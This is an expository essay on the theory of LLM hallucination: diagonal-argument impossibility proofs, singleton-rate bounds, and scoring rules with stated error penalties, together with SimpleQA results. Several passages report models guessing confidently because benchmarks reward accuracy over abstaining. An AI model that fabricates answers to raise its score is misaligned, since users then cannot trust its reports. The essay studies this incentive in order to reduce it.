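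Model 0 answered all three questions correctly by ordinary standards, but it disagrees with $f$ on every one. The only two answers in the table that are wrong by those standards, "Chicago" from Model 1 and 29 from Model 2, both match $f$. The proof requires a function that contradicts the models, whether or not that function's answers are true.

The full proof has infinitely many rows and columns, with a separate row for each training stage of each model. The definition of $f$ is not circular, even though $f$ depends on the models' answers and those answers depend on training examples taken from $f$. The proof leaves the reason implicit. In the paper's numbering, the model in row $k$ has seen at most $k$ examples. If training goes through the questions in order, these examples are among $s_0$ to $s_{k-1}$, and their values of $f$ are already fixed when $f(s_k)$ is chosen. Each model therefore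 gives a wrong answer to a question it has not seen.

A fourth theorem in the paper applies the same idea to rankings, such as a ranking of films. The model learns the order of the first $2n$ items and must then say which of the next two ranks higher. The proof defines the true ranking to put those two items in the opposite order from the model's answer, so the answer is wrong.

### The order of the quantifiers

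The three main theorems are as follows:

- **Theorem 1.** For every computably enumerable list of models, there is a computable function $f$ such that every model on the list, at every stage of training, is wrong on at least one question.
- **Theorem 2.** For every such list, there is a computable $f$ such that every model on it, at every stage, is wrong on infinitely many questions.
- **Theorem 3.** For every computable model, there is a computable $f$ such that the model, at every stage, is wrong on infinitely many questions.

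Theorem 2 requires a stronger construction, in which $f(s_k)$ differs from the answers in all rows from 0 to $k$. The model in row $k$ is then wrong on every question from $s_k$ onwards, which means all but finitely many. People who use LLMs do not find them wrong this often.

Each theorem fixes the models first and then chooses the function $f$. Theorem 3 allows a different $f$ for each model, as Xu and colleagues state in a footnote. This order cannot be reversed, because no single computable function makes every computable model hallucinate. If $f$ is computable, some program computes it, and that program counts as a model that never makes a mistake.

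For a similar reason, Theorem 1 cannot cover all computable models at once. No program can list them all, because the diagonal function would then be computable and therefore on the list, yet it differs from everything on the list. When Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) restate the theorems in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, they wrongly say that all computable LLMs can be computably enumerated because there are only countably many. Countability means only that a numbered list exists, not that a program can produce it. Their version of Theorem 1 still holds because it assumes a suitable list.

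Their proof of Theorem 2 guarantees only one error per model, not infinitely many. To choose which model to contradict on question $k$, they take the remainder when $k$ is divided by $k+1$. This is always $k$, so they contradict each model only once. Using the original construction fixes the proof.

### What a model can learn without error

Xu and colleagues also prove a positive result in an appendix (Theorem E3). For every computably enumerable list of functions, there is a model that can learn any function on the list perfectly from a finite number of examples.

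In the standard method, the model goes down the list and uses the first function that agrees with all the examples so far. Suppose the true function is fifth. Each of the four before it either is the same function under another description or gives a wrong answer somewhere, and one example of a question it gets wrong is enough to rule it out. After at most four such examples, the model answers every question correctly, including those it has never seen.

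Since the polynomial-time functions can be listed, one model can learn any of them in this way. The negative theorems do not contradict this. If the list in Theorem 1 contains every polynomial-time function, then $f$ differs from all of them and so takes longer than polynomial time to compute. For that list, Theorem 1 shows only that polynomial-time programs cannot compute a certain function that requires more than polynomial time.

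Some familiar problems take too long to solve in this sense. One is listing every string of $n$ letters using only "a" and "b", since there are $2^n$ of them. Xu and colleagues tested this on Llama and GPT models in 2023 and 2024, and even the best failed at $n = 7$. A short program can print all 128 strings of that length instantly, so the models were making a more ordinary kind of mistake, and the test is poor evidence for the theorem.

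### From the formal world to the real one

Xu and colleagues argue that LLMs cannot be free of hallucination in the real world either, because "the formal world is a part of the real world". Mohsin and colleagues write that "hallucination-free LLMs are mathematically impossible".

This does not follow, because the theorems show only that no model can learn every computable function. People want a model to learn one function, or a modest family of them, that gives Pelosi's birthplace as Baltimore and 12 + 13 as 25. That may be possible even though learning every computable function is not. To apply the result to this case, one would have to show that the truths people ask about form a function that is hard for actual models to learn. Theorem E3 rules this out for every function on a list known in advance.

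The definition also makes inevitability easy to prove, because one wrong answer on any prompt is enough, and the prompts include strings longer than anyone will ever type. If prompts have a maximum length, there are finitely many of them, and a table of correct answers is a computable function that never fails. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ prompts of exactly 100 tokens, so the table would be too large to build, but this limit comes from its size and not from the diagonal argument.

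Xu and colleagues also conclude, as what they call a direct corollary, that without external aids such as human control or a knowledge base, LLMs "cannot be used automatically in any safety-critical decision-making". There may be good reasons for this policy, but the theorem isn't one of them, because it applies equally to the software in an autopilot. There is some function that the autopilot fails to compute, but the passengers' safety depends on whether it computes the right one for flying that aircraft.

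The best case for practical relevance uses a function that is fixed in advance, matters to people and is not computable. Mohsin and colleagues use the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop. Suppose a model answered this wrongly for only finitely many programs. A table could store the correct answers for those programs, and the model could handle the rest. Together they would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible, so the model must be wrong about infinitely many programs. The argument is sound, and programmers do ask whether a loop will finish, but it assumes that the model always answers yes or no.

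### Saying "I don't know"

Under Xu and colleagues' definition, "I don't know" is an error unless it is the value of $f$ for that prompt. A model that replied "I don't know" to everything would therefore hallucinate with respect to nearly every function. This conflicts with their statement, in discussing the theorem, that an LLM which never answers will never hallucinate.

They limit the result to "useful" models, meaning those that eventually answer some question outside their training data. They say any such model will hallucinate "in some formal world". This claim is true but weak, because it means only that the training data are logically compatible with a different answer to the new question. Philosophers call this the problem of induction.

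Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a counterexample to the claim that hallucination is inevitable. Their system combines a database of questions and answers, such as the chemical symbol for gold, with a calculator for well-formed sums like 3 + 8, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It answers infinitely many questions and never says anything false. They do hold that base models will make errors, but for statistical reasons that do not depend on computability. A later version of the work in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), describes hallucination as a result of training objectives and evaluation incentives "rather than an inherent LLM deficiency".

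The counterexample does not refute Theorem 3, because Xu and colleagues' definition counts "I don't know" as a hallucination whenever $f$ gives an answer. Even the calculator hallucinates under this definition if $f$ maps 3 + 8 to 12. The two papers define errors differently, and Kalai and colleagues' definition is closer to ordinary usage, since few people would call an honest refusal a hallucination. But their example shows only that a system can avoid falsehood. That system would be a poor assistant, and it is harder to determine how much a model can answer while avoiding falsehood.

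### Infinitely many errors with a tiny probability

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the negative theorem and strengthen it. They replace the single correct response with a set of acceptable ones, so both "Baltimore" and "In Baltimore, Maryland" can be right. They then prove that there is a single ground truth against which every computable model is wrong on infinitely many prompts.

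This reverses the order of the quantifiers, which is impossible if the ground truth is computable. Suzuki and colleagues drop that assumption. They number all computable models in a list, which exists even though no program can print it, and for prompt number $k$ they pick a response that none of the first $k$ models gives. The resulting function is not computable. They argue that nobody can guarantee that the real ground truth is computable, so a reply to the inevitability claim should not assume that it is.

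They reply that an infinite set of errors can have a very small probability. Suppose users ask question 1 with probability 1/2, question 2 with probability 1/4, question 3 with probability 1/8, and so on. A model that is wrong on every question from 21 onwards makes infinitely many errors, but users will meet one only about once in a million questions. The paper therefore measures the *hallucination probability*. This is the same as Gumaan's hallucination risk if we count any response outside the acceptable set as a hallucination and average over the distribution of users' prompts.

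The main theorem is that a certain training method can make this probability as small as one likes, with as much confidence as one likes, whatever the ground truth and whatever the distribution. It has three conditions:

- The training prompts are independent draws from the same distribution as the prompts that the model will later face.
- Every response in the training data is acceptable.
- There is enough data. To know in advance how much is enough, one also needs some information about how long prompts tend to be.

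The training method in the proof is rote memorisation. The program stores every example, returns the stored response if the prompt is in its training data, and otherwise returns an empty string. As the data grow, the chance that a prompt is not among them falls towards zero.

The amount of data needed is enormous. Suppose prompts are written in a 27-character alphabet and 99.6% of them are at most 20 characters long. The paper's formula then gives about $2 \times 10^{34}$ examples to guarantee a hallucination probability below 1% with 99% confidence, whereas the largest training corpora have around $2 \times 10^{13}$ tokens. Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge this problem and do not recommend memorisation. They argue from a second theorem that no method can avoid the problem without exploiting regularities in language. Their aim is to show, apparently correctly, that the diagonal argument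 sets no positive lower bound on the error rate, so when hallucinations cause trouble in practice, the data or the algorithm is at fault.

The memoriser is also closely related to Kalai and colleagues' database. The memoriser's output is never fabricated, and its only "hallucinations" are empty strings. If empty strings counted as abstentions, its hallucination probability would be zero from the first example, and the theorem would describe how quickly it learns to answer more questions.

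Suzuki and colleagues say that whether a tiny probability is negligible depends on the use. They cite Claude Shannon's source coding theorem, the basis of data compression, where engineers accept a small chance of losing information. The comparison is less reassuring for safety. At a billion prompts a day, an error rate of one in a million means a thousand errors a day, and these could be concentrated in rare medical questions. An attacker can also choose prompts that ordinary users almost never type, which violates the first condition.

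### Retrieval as an oracle

*Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, AAAI 2026) proposes a way around the negative theorems. It first extends the diagonal argument to models that sample their answers, by building a ground truth that rejects each model's most probable response. It then considers retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a collection of documents and gives the results to the LLM along with the question.

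They model the search as an *oracle*, which in computability theory is an imaginary device that answers every question of some kind in a single step, even if no program could answer them all. Their "Oracle Escape Theorem" states that there is a ground truth on which every ordinary model hallucinates but a model with an oracle never does. They call this an "absolute escape".

The proof defines the correct answer to each question as whatever the oracle answers. The model with the oracle repeats this answer, so it is always correct. This holds for oracles but gives no reason to think that retrieval works. If the document collection wrongly gives Chicago as Pelosi's birthplace, a model that copies this error is still correct under the proof's definition.

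Real retrieval is a program that searches a finite collection, not an oracle, so an LLM combined with it is still a computable function, and Theorem 3 applies to the combination. (Xu and colleagues say that Theorem 3 is "inapplicable" to models with external knowledge, because these receive information about $f$ from outside their training examples. This is right if the source is guaranteed to report $f$ correctly, but not if its contents were fixed before $f$ was constructed.) Even a real oracle would not remove the limitation entirely, because one can list all the programs that use a given oracle and build a new function that contradicts each of them, as before.

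Wang and colleagues' own experiment shows the difference between retrieval and an oracle. They gave a small model, Mistral-7B, invented scientific facts, such as that the element "Aurorium" is a room-temperature superconductor. With retrieval, it answered about 98.6% of 1,000 questions correctly, whereas an oracle would have given 100%. When they corrupted the data with 15% noise, the system scored 76.5% for robustness. A hybrid that also trained the model on frequently requested facts was slightly less accurate, at 96.5%, but scored 92.3% with the noise. Retrieval evidently helps by supplying facts that the model lacks, but how much it helps depends on the quality of the documents and the search.

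The paper ends by proposing a safety rule, "Computational Class Alignment". In high-stakes uses, the complexity of a task must lie within the computational class of the system that performs it, and the system should abstain from harder tasks. The rule would sensibly stop people from relying on an LLM to solve the halting problem. It would be difficult to enforce in general, since by Rice's theorem no program can check, for every system, whether it computes a given function. It would also miss most of the errors people complain about. Looking up a birthplace is within the computational class of any LLM, but the toy model still names the wrong city 39% of the time at temperature 1.

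## Hallucination as a classification error, and why tests reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues trace hallucinations to statistics and incentives, not to the limits of computation. They argue that pretraining produces errors about facts that follow no pattern, even if every sentence in the corpus is true. Later training fails to remove these errors because most tests reward guessing more than admitting ignorance.

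*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) began this work by proving a lower bound on errors for models that generate text without a prompt. The September 2025 preprint extended the analysis to cover prompts and abstention, and added the argument that tests reward guessing. The April 2026 *Nature* article added an experiment.

### An unspecified set of errors

Kalai and colleagues divide a finite set of plausible texts into a set $V$ of valid texts and a set $E$ of errors. They avoid defining hallucination and don't say what makes a text an error. If the model generates text $x$ with probability $\hat p(x)$, its error rate is the total probability of the errors, $\text{err} = \hat p(E)$.

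The proof therefore doesn't depend on how the disputes in the earlier sections are resolved. One evaluator may put a statement in $E$ because it is false about the world, and another because it contradicts a supplied document, but the same theorem applies to both. "I don't know" can go in $V$. $E$ can also include spelling mistakes and miscounted letters, so one can ask why models rarely misspell words but often invent dates.

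Whoever applies the theorem must define $E$. A biography with one wrong date belongs to $E$ just as much as one that is wrong throughout, and a hedged answer such as "possibly Chicago" must be placed either in $E$ or outside it. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They add that the division can't handle a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones, because the mistake isn't visible in the prompt and response. By Carnap's tests, this is hardly an explication of "hallucination", since $E$ could be any set of texts. Its value depends on what the theorem shows about particular choices of $E$.

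### The "Is it valid?" problem

The theorem compares generating text with judging it. In the "Is-It-Valid" (IIV) problem, a judge labels texts as valid or errors. Half the texts come from the training distribution $p$, which by assumption contains no errors. The other half come uniformly at random from $E$, the set of errors.

Any language model can act as the judge. It accepts a text as valid if it gives that text a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of errors, and rejects it otherwise. If $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of texts that it labels wrongly, then

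$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $\delta$ is the difference between the probabilities that the model and the training distribution give to the set of accepted texts. The proof counts the judge's two kinds of mistake separately:

1. If the judge accepts an error, the model generates that error with probability above $1/|E|$. The test contains it with probability $1/(2|E|)$. The model therefore generates accepted errors at least twice as often as they appear in the test.
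2. Let $B$ be the set of rejected texts. Training texts are all valid, so $p(B)$ is the share of them that the judge wrongly rejects. They make up half of the test, so this mistake adds $p(B)/2$ to $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$.
3. The model generates texts in $B$ with probability at least $p(B) - \delta$. (The gap is the same for rejected texts as for accepted ones, because each distribution adds up to 1.)
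4. Some of the texts in $B$ are valid, but there are at most $|V|$ of them, each with probability at most $1/|E|$. The model therefore generates rejected errors with probability at least $p(B) - \delta - |V|/|E|$.
5. Adding the errors in steps 1 and 4 gives the theorem.

Suppose the plausible texts are statements that one of 100 people was born on one of 365 dates. There are 100 true statements and 36,400 false ones, and the training distribution gives each true statement a probability of 1%. The model has seen the birthdays of 80 people and reproduces them perfectly. For each of the other 20, it spreads the 1% evenly over all 365 dates.

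Each statement about those 20 people has probability 1/36,500, just under the threshold of 1/36,400, so the judge rejects them all. It is wrong to reject the 20 true ones, which make up 10% of the test. The model and the training distribution both give the accepted texts a total probability of 80%, so $\delta$ is zero. The theorem gives an error rate of at least 20% − 0.3%, or 19.7%, and the actual rate is 19.9%.

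The bound is this close only because the errors in $E$ are plausible. Suppose we add to $E$ a million absurd statements that the model never generates. The model's error rate stays at 19.9%, but the bound falls to 0.7%, because most of the errors in the test are now absurd statements, which the judge correctly rejects. Restricting the theorem to "plausible" texts is meant to prevent this, but no one has a list of all plausible texts, so the theorem is better at explaining errors than at predicting a real model's error rate.

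In the version with prompts, the middle term becomes the largest number of valid responses to any prompt divided by the smallest number of erroneous responses to any prompt. For birthdays this is 2/364, since the right date and "I don't know" are both valid and the other 364 dates are errors. This version assumes that the training data consist of valid dialogues whose prompts come from the same distribution as users' prompts. Kalai and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic but expect even more errors when it doesn't hold.

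### Why an honest model counts as miscalibrated

The theorem holds for every model, including one that never makes an error. If developers train the model in the example to say "I don't know" instead of guessing about the 20 people, its error rate becomes zero. But it gives accepted texts, which now include "I don't know", a probability of 100%, while the training distribution gives them 80%. So $\delta$ is 20%, and the theorem no longer implies any errors.

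Kalai and colleagues describe $\delta$ as a measure of miscalibration. This is confusing because people usually call a forecaster calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which the forecast is 30%. A model that says "I don't know" exactly when it doesn't know sounds very well calibrated, but it is miscalibrated by the theorem's measure because "I don't know" appears more often in its answers than in the training text. Kalai and Vempala warn that their result does not make hallucination inevitable, although their title could easily suggest that it does.

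There is a good reason to expect a small $\delta$ after pretraining. Suppose we multiply the probability of every accepted text by a number $s$ and rescale so that the total is still 1. If $L$ is the pretraining loss, the average of $-\log \hat p(x)$ over training texts, then

$$\left|\frac{dL}{ds}\right|_{s=1} = |\hat p(T) - p(T)| = \delta$$

where $T$ is the set of accepted texts. If $\delta$ is not zero, a small change in $s$ lowers the loss, so training has not yet reached a minimum. The argument requires a network flexible enough to make this adjustment.

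The direct evidence is limited. OpenAI found that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, but less closely afterwards. Kalai and Vempala point out that this multiple-choice calibration differs from the kind their theorem uses.

Adding "I don't know" to the training text wouldn't be enough to prevent hallucination. A model that imitates the text learns how often its writers said they didn't know the answer to each kind of question. The gaps in the writers' knowledge differ from the gaps in the model's, so the model may still guess a birthday that the writers knew but that wasn't in the training text.

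### Facts that appear once

The theorem is more informative when the facts follow no pattern. A person's name doesn't reveal their birthday, so a model can give the birthday reliably only if it was in the training data. The model's error rate therefore depends on how often it is asked for a birthday that was not in that data.

Alan Turing devised an estimate for problems like this, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose ten statements about birthdays include six about Einstein, two about Pelosi and one each about two private people. If we remove a statement at random, there is a 2 in 10 chance that its subject doesn't appear in the other nine, so we estimate a 20% chance that the next statement will be about someone new. In general, the estimate is the share of examples whose subject appears exactly once. Kalai and colleagues call this the singleton rate, $\text{sr}$, and leave out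 examples that answer "I don't know".

The bound assumes that each question's correct answer is picked uniformly at random, independently of the others. Since training reveals nothing about an unseen birthday, we can treat the date as drawn after training. Suppose the judge accepts a share $q$ of the possible dates. It then rejects the true date with probability $1-q$ and accepts a random wrong one with probability $q$. The test weights these two mistakes equally, so the judge is wrong half of the time on unseen questions, whatever $q$ is. Unseen questions therefore add half their probability to the judge's error rate. The theorem doubles that rate, so they contribute their full probability to the bound.

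With $N$ training examples, and with probability at least 99%, the result is

$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta$$

where $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can do almost this well, with an error rate of at most $\text{sr} - \text{sr}/(\max_c |E_c| + 1) + 13/\sqrt N$. For a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates and $\delta = 0$, the bounds are:

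| Training examples | Errors of any calibrated model, at least | Errors of the best calibrated model, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | no information | 24.1% |
| 1 million | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| 10 billion | 19.3% | 20.0% |

In this argument the truth is drawn at random, rather than chosen to contradict the models as in the previous section's diagonal argument, and the result is a rate of errors that users would encounter. This doesn't conflict with Suzuki and colleagues' proof that enough data can make errors as rare as one likes, because the singleton rate can fall as the data grow. But it may fall slowly, as Kalai and Vempala note that in data with many rare items, the share that appears only once often stays roughly constant as the dataset grows.

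Both the preprint and the *Nature* article summarise the bound by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, models should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. This is easy to misapply, because the formula divides the number of singletons by the number of training examples, not the number of distinct facts. Suppose the data mention eight people's birthdays 100 times each and two people's once each. Then 20% of the facts appear once, but the singleton rate is 2/802, or 0.25%. The resulting error rate also assumes that each question is asked as often as it appears in the training data, so it would be too low for users who mostly ask about obscure people.

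### Errors that the singleton bound does not explain

Pelosi's birthplace presumably appears many times in any large corpus, so the singleton bound doesn't explain why a model would answer "Chicago". The bound doesn't explain invented references to books and articles either, though they are one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. Authors, publishers and indexes repeat publication details, so few of these details should be singletons.

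Kalai and colleagues attribute such cases to poor models, another common cause of classification errors. They illustrate this with a trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two. It has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind" or "his mind". Both prompts end in "out of", so the model gives "her mind" the same probability $q$ each time. Its average error rate is $\frac{1}{2}(1-q) + \frac{1}{2}q$, or one half, however much text it is trained on.

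Newer models can have similar weaknesses. Asked ten times to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", whose tokens are "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 each time. DeepSeek-R1, which writes a chain-of-thought, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. Kalai and colleagues also list other causes of error, including prompts unlike the training data, errors in the training data, and problems that are too hard to compute, such as breaking a secure code.

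This makes the framework broad but hard to refute, because it can explain invented rare facts by the singleton rate and invented common facts by a poor model. The singleton bound is still testable, because changing how many facts appear exactly once in the training data should change the error rate.

### Experiments on the singleton bound

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested this prediction on small models. They first trained simple models that predict each item from the previous one, using 10,000 film records listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose roughly linearly from about 0 to 50%. Miscalibration also rose, so the error rate could stay below the singleton rate without violating the bound.

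They then fine-tuned four language models, two versions each of T5 and GPT-2, on invented biographies. Fewer singletons again meant fewer hallucinations. In one test, they deliberately increased miscalibration by repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training. Hallucinations by the smaller T5 model fell by about 40%, while its accuracy when asked for specific facts stayed roughly the same. (Without the repetition, accuracy would have continued to improve slightly.)

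For both GPT-2 models, however, late repetition increased hallucinations, and only early repetition reduced them, by 8 to 10%. This is compatible with the theorem, in which miscalibration lowers the minimum error rate but not necessarily the actual one. Miao and Kearns did not try to verify the inequality exactly, because the size of each effect varied greatly between models and datasets. The evidence is not fully independent, because Kalai and Vempala were the paper's two named reviewers. It is also not easy to extend to frontier models, because T5 and GPT-2 are tiny by current standards.

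A newer experiment challenges the assumption that unseen facts follow no pattern. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* that under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, a model has almost no chance of stating a truth it hasn't seen. Scientists regularly state such truths, because what they know makes some untested hypotheses more likely than others.

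They therefore add a "frontier" of unseen statements, each of which has a probability between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ of being true. If a model generates statements from this frontier, its expected ratio of discoveries to hallucinations lies between $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ and $\beta/(1-\beta)$. For probabilities between 10% and 25%, the ratio is one discovery for every three to nine hallucinations.

To test this, Uzunoglu and colleagues trained two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b-it, on materials from a 2024 database and asked them for materials that first appeared in the 2025 version. Both models found more of these as the singleton rate rose. In a separate test of gpt-oss-20b on unseen materials from the 2024 database, hallucinations and discoveries rose together. When they trained gpt-oss-20b on the same data three or five times, miscalibration grew with the singleton rate and the benefit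 for discovery disappeared.

A "singleton" in this experiment was a combination of chemical elements that occurred once, not a single fact. Only an exact match with the recorded material counted as a discovery, so other materials that met the specification did not count. Even so, the results suggest that removing rare facts from the training data to reduce hallucinations could also make a model less useful for science.

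### Why a right-or-wrong test rewards guessing

Post-training can break the link between calibration and error by teaching a model to abstain. Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage abstaining. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". They prove that abstaining on such a test is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes.

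The proof starts from the fact that one of finitely many possible answers is correct, so the test-taker must assign at least one of them a probability above zero. Choosing that answer has an expected score equal to its probability, while abstaining scores zero. For a completely unknown birthday, a random guess has an expected score of 1/365.

The result assumes that every question has a correct answer other than an abstention, which is false for tests that include unanswerable questions and give credit for saying that they are unanswerable. Otherwise the mathematics is hard to dispute, and the main open question is whether such scores influence how developers train their models.

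Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten prominent benchmarks they examined graded answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 points for a response that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair response with some hallucinations, so guessing may score higher than "I don't know" there too.

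They also compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

O4-mini has the higher accuracy, although it made almost four times as many errors as GPT-5-mini. When both models were told to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini answered nearly every question and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, against 20.2% for o4-mini. GPT-5-mini could evidently answer at least as many questions correctly, but had guessed less often without that instruction.

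The comparison supports the claim that scoring by accuracy rewards guessing, but it weakens the claim that benchmarks explain why hallucinations persist. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though abstaining lowered its accuracy score. Developers choose their own training rewards, and a public leaderboard is only one influence on that choice. The proof concerns the best strategy for a test-taker and can't show how strongly leaderboards influence developers.

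### Stating the penalty in the question

The usual remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers, as some national exams do. If a wrong answer costs $L$ points and the chance of being right is $q$, answering has an expected score of $q - (1-q)L$. This is better than the zero for abstaining if

$$q > t = \frac{L}{1+L}$$

Kalai and colleagues propose writing this rule into each question, and call this an open rubric. For example, the prompt might include a warning that each error loses 3 points and an instruction to answer only if the model is more than 75% confident. They use four penalties. The last column below gives the toy model's expected score for answering "Baltimore", assuming the 53.4% probability it assigns to that answer is a fair estimate of its chance of being right.

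| Penalty $L$ | Threshold $t$ | Expected score for "Baltimore" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.86 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −3.66 |

The model should therefore answer under the first two rules and abstain under the others. (The preprint misprints the penalty for the 0.75 threshold as 2, which would correspond to a threshold of two thirds.)

The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on the use, since a wrong guess about an acronym does less harm than one about the weight limit of a lift. If a test didn't state its penalty, developers would have to guess which threshold the evaluator had in mind, and a model suited to one threshold would lose points under another. Stating the penalty lets one model do well at every threshold by adjusting how often it abstains, which the preprint calls "behavioral calibration". Evaluators can check this by counting right and wrong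 answers at each threshold, without asking the model to report its confidence.

Reported confidence can be a poor guide to hallucination. A model that reports 0% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated if it is always wrong and as badly calibrated as possible if it is always right.

### The SimpleQA experiment

The *Nature* article tests whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a method that reduces hallucinations. The method has a model answer each question twice and then judge whether its two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and if not, it abstains. (Such self-checks are the subject of a later section.)

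In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tried this on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with four then-frontier models. Each pair in the table gives the average score without and with the method. "Hidden" means that the prompt did not mention the scoring rule.

| Model | Penalty 0, hidden | Penalty 1, hidden | Penalty 0, stated | Penalty 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
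| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The method lowered every model's score under ordinary accuracy, which has no penalty and no stated rule, but raised every score when the rules were stated, including those for penalties of 3 and 9. Kalai and colleagues conclude that open rubrics consistently encourage developers to adopt the method, while accuracy discourages them.

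The gains in the table's fourth column don't show that stating the rule makes abstention compatible with high accuracy. When the prompt stated that there was no penalty, the researchers changed the method so that the model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained. A developer who cared only about ordinary accuracy could do the same without a stated rule. With a penalty of 1, the original method helped every model even when the rule was hidden, so the penalty itself provides much of the incentive.

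Stating the rule also had a separate effect. Without the method, telling the models about the penalty of 1 raised Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. Models also abstained more as the threshold rose, with one exception, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models had negative scores without the method, so a program that answered "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher.

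The choice of penalty also changes the ranking. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest accuracy under the hidden rule, but the scores imply that it declined to answer about a third of the questions. With a hidden penalty of 1, it moved ahead of GPT-5 and Grok 4.

Kalai and colleagues note that they used default settings and did not adjust for cost, so the experiment is not a controlled comparison of the models. Another language model, GPT-4.1, graded the answers. The questions were short and factual, with one right answer each, while users often want long answers that may be partly right. Users also rarely state a confidence threshold, and a model that abstains well when the prompt includes the penalty may still guess when the prompt leaves it out. The experiment measured the incentive to adopt one method, but it did not test the prediction that developers would respond to new scoring rules by producing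 more reliable models.

### Error penalties in 2026

Some evaluations already penalise errors. The *Nature* article cites a "net score" in Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, which adds a point for each correct answer and subtracts one for each error. Answering therefore raises the expected score only when the model's confidence is above 50%. Kalai and colleagues prefer the net score to plain accuracy but suggest stating the scoring rule in the prompts, which would make it an open rubric.

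Results for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released two days after the article appeared, show how much the choice of score can matter. The website Live in the Future reports that the model reached 57% accuracy, then a record, on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by the company Artificial Analysis, but had a hallucination rate of nearly nine in ten. That rate must refer only to the 43% of questions that the model did not answer correctly, so it gave wrong answers to almost 39% of all questions. Its average score would be about 0.18 with a penalty of 1 per error, and about −0.59 with a penalty of 3, well below the score of zero for never answering.

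## Generating only valid text, and detecting invalid text, from examples

Kalai and colleagues' bound depends on how often facts appear in the training data. Another line of theory mostly sets frequencies aside and deals with learners that are given only true statements. It covers whether such a learner, given more and more of them, will eventually stop producing false ones, and whether another program could detect if it has.

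### A game between an adversary and a learner

*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) models generating valid text from examples as a game between a learner and an adversary. A language is any infinite set of strings, such as all grammatical sentences or all true statements. The learner has a finite or infinite list of candidate languages $L_1, L_2, L_3, \ldots$ and can check whether a given string belongs to a given candidate. The adversary secretly picks one candidate as the target $K$ and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, as long as every string in $K$ eventually appears. At each step the learner outputs a string that the adversary has not yet revealed, and is never told whether that string is in $K$.

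A hallucination is an output outside $K$. For example, if the candidates are possible states of the world and the strings are statements, $K$ contains "Nancy Pelosi was born in Baltimore" but not "Nancy Pelosi was born in Chicago". The learner *generates in the limit* if, after some finite step, it never hallucinates again. The basic game has no prompts, but Kleinberg and Mullainathan extend their result to generation from prompts.

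### Why naming the language is harder than generating from it

In 1967, Mark Gold studied a version in which the learner must name the target. This is easy if the target is the set of positive multiples of an unknown number. The learner guesses the smallest number revealed so far, and this guess is always right once the adversary has revealed the unknown number itself.

For some other collections, no learner can succeed. Kleinberg and Mullainathan show this with arithmetic progressions. In a simpler version, the candidates are "all integers" and, for each $n = 0, 1, 2, \ldots$, "all integers from $-n$ up". The adversary starts by revealing 0, 1, 2 and so on. At some point the learner must guess "from 0 up", because the adversary could continue upwards forever and make that the target. Once the learner does so, the adversary reveals −1 and continues upwards until the guess changes to "from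 −1 up", then reveals −2, and so on. The adversary eventually reveals every integer, so the target is "all integers" and the learner has been wrong infinitely often.

Generating from the same collection is trivial. Any candidate that contains a number also contains all larger numbers, so the learner can always output one more than the largest number revealed so far.

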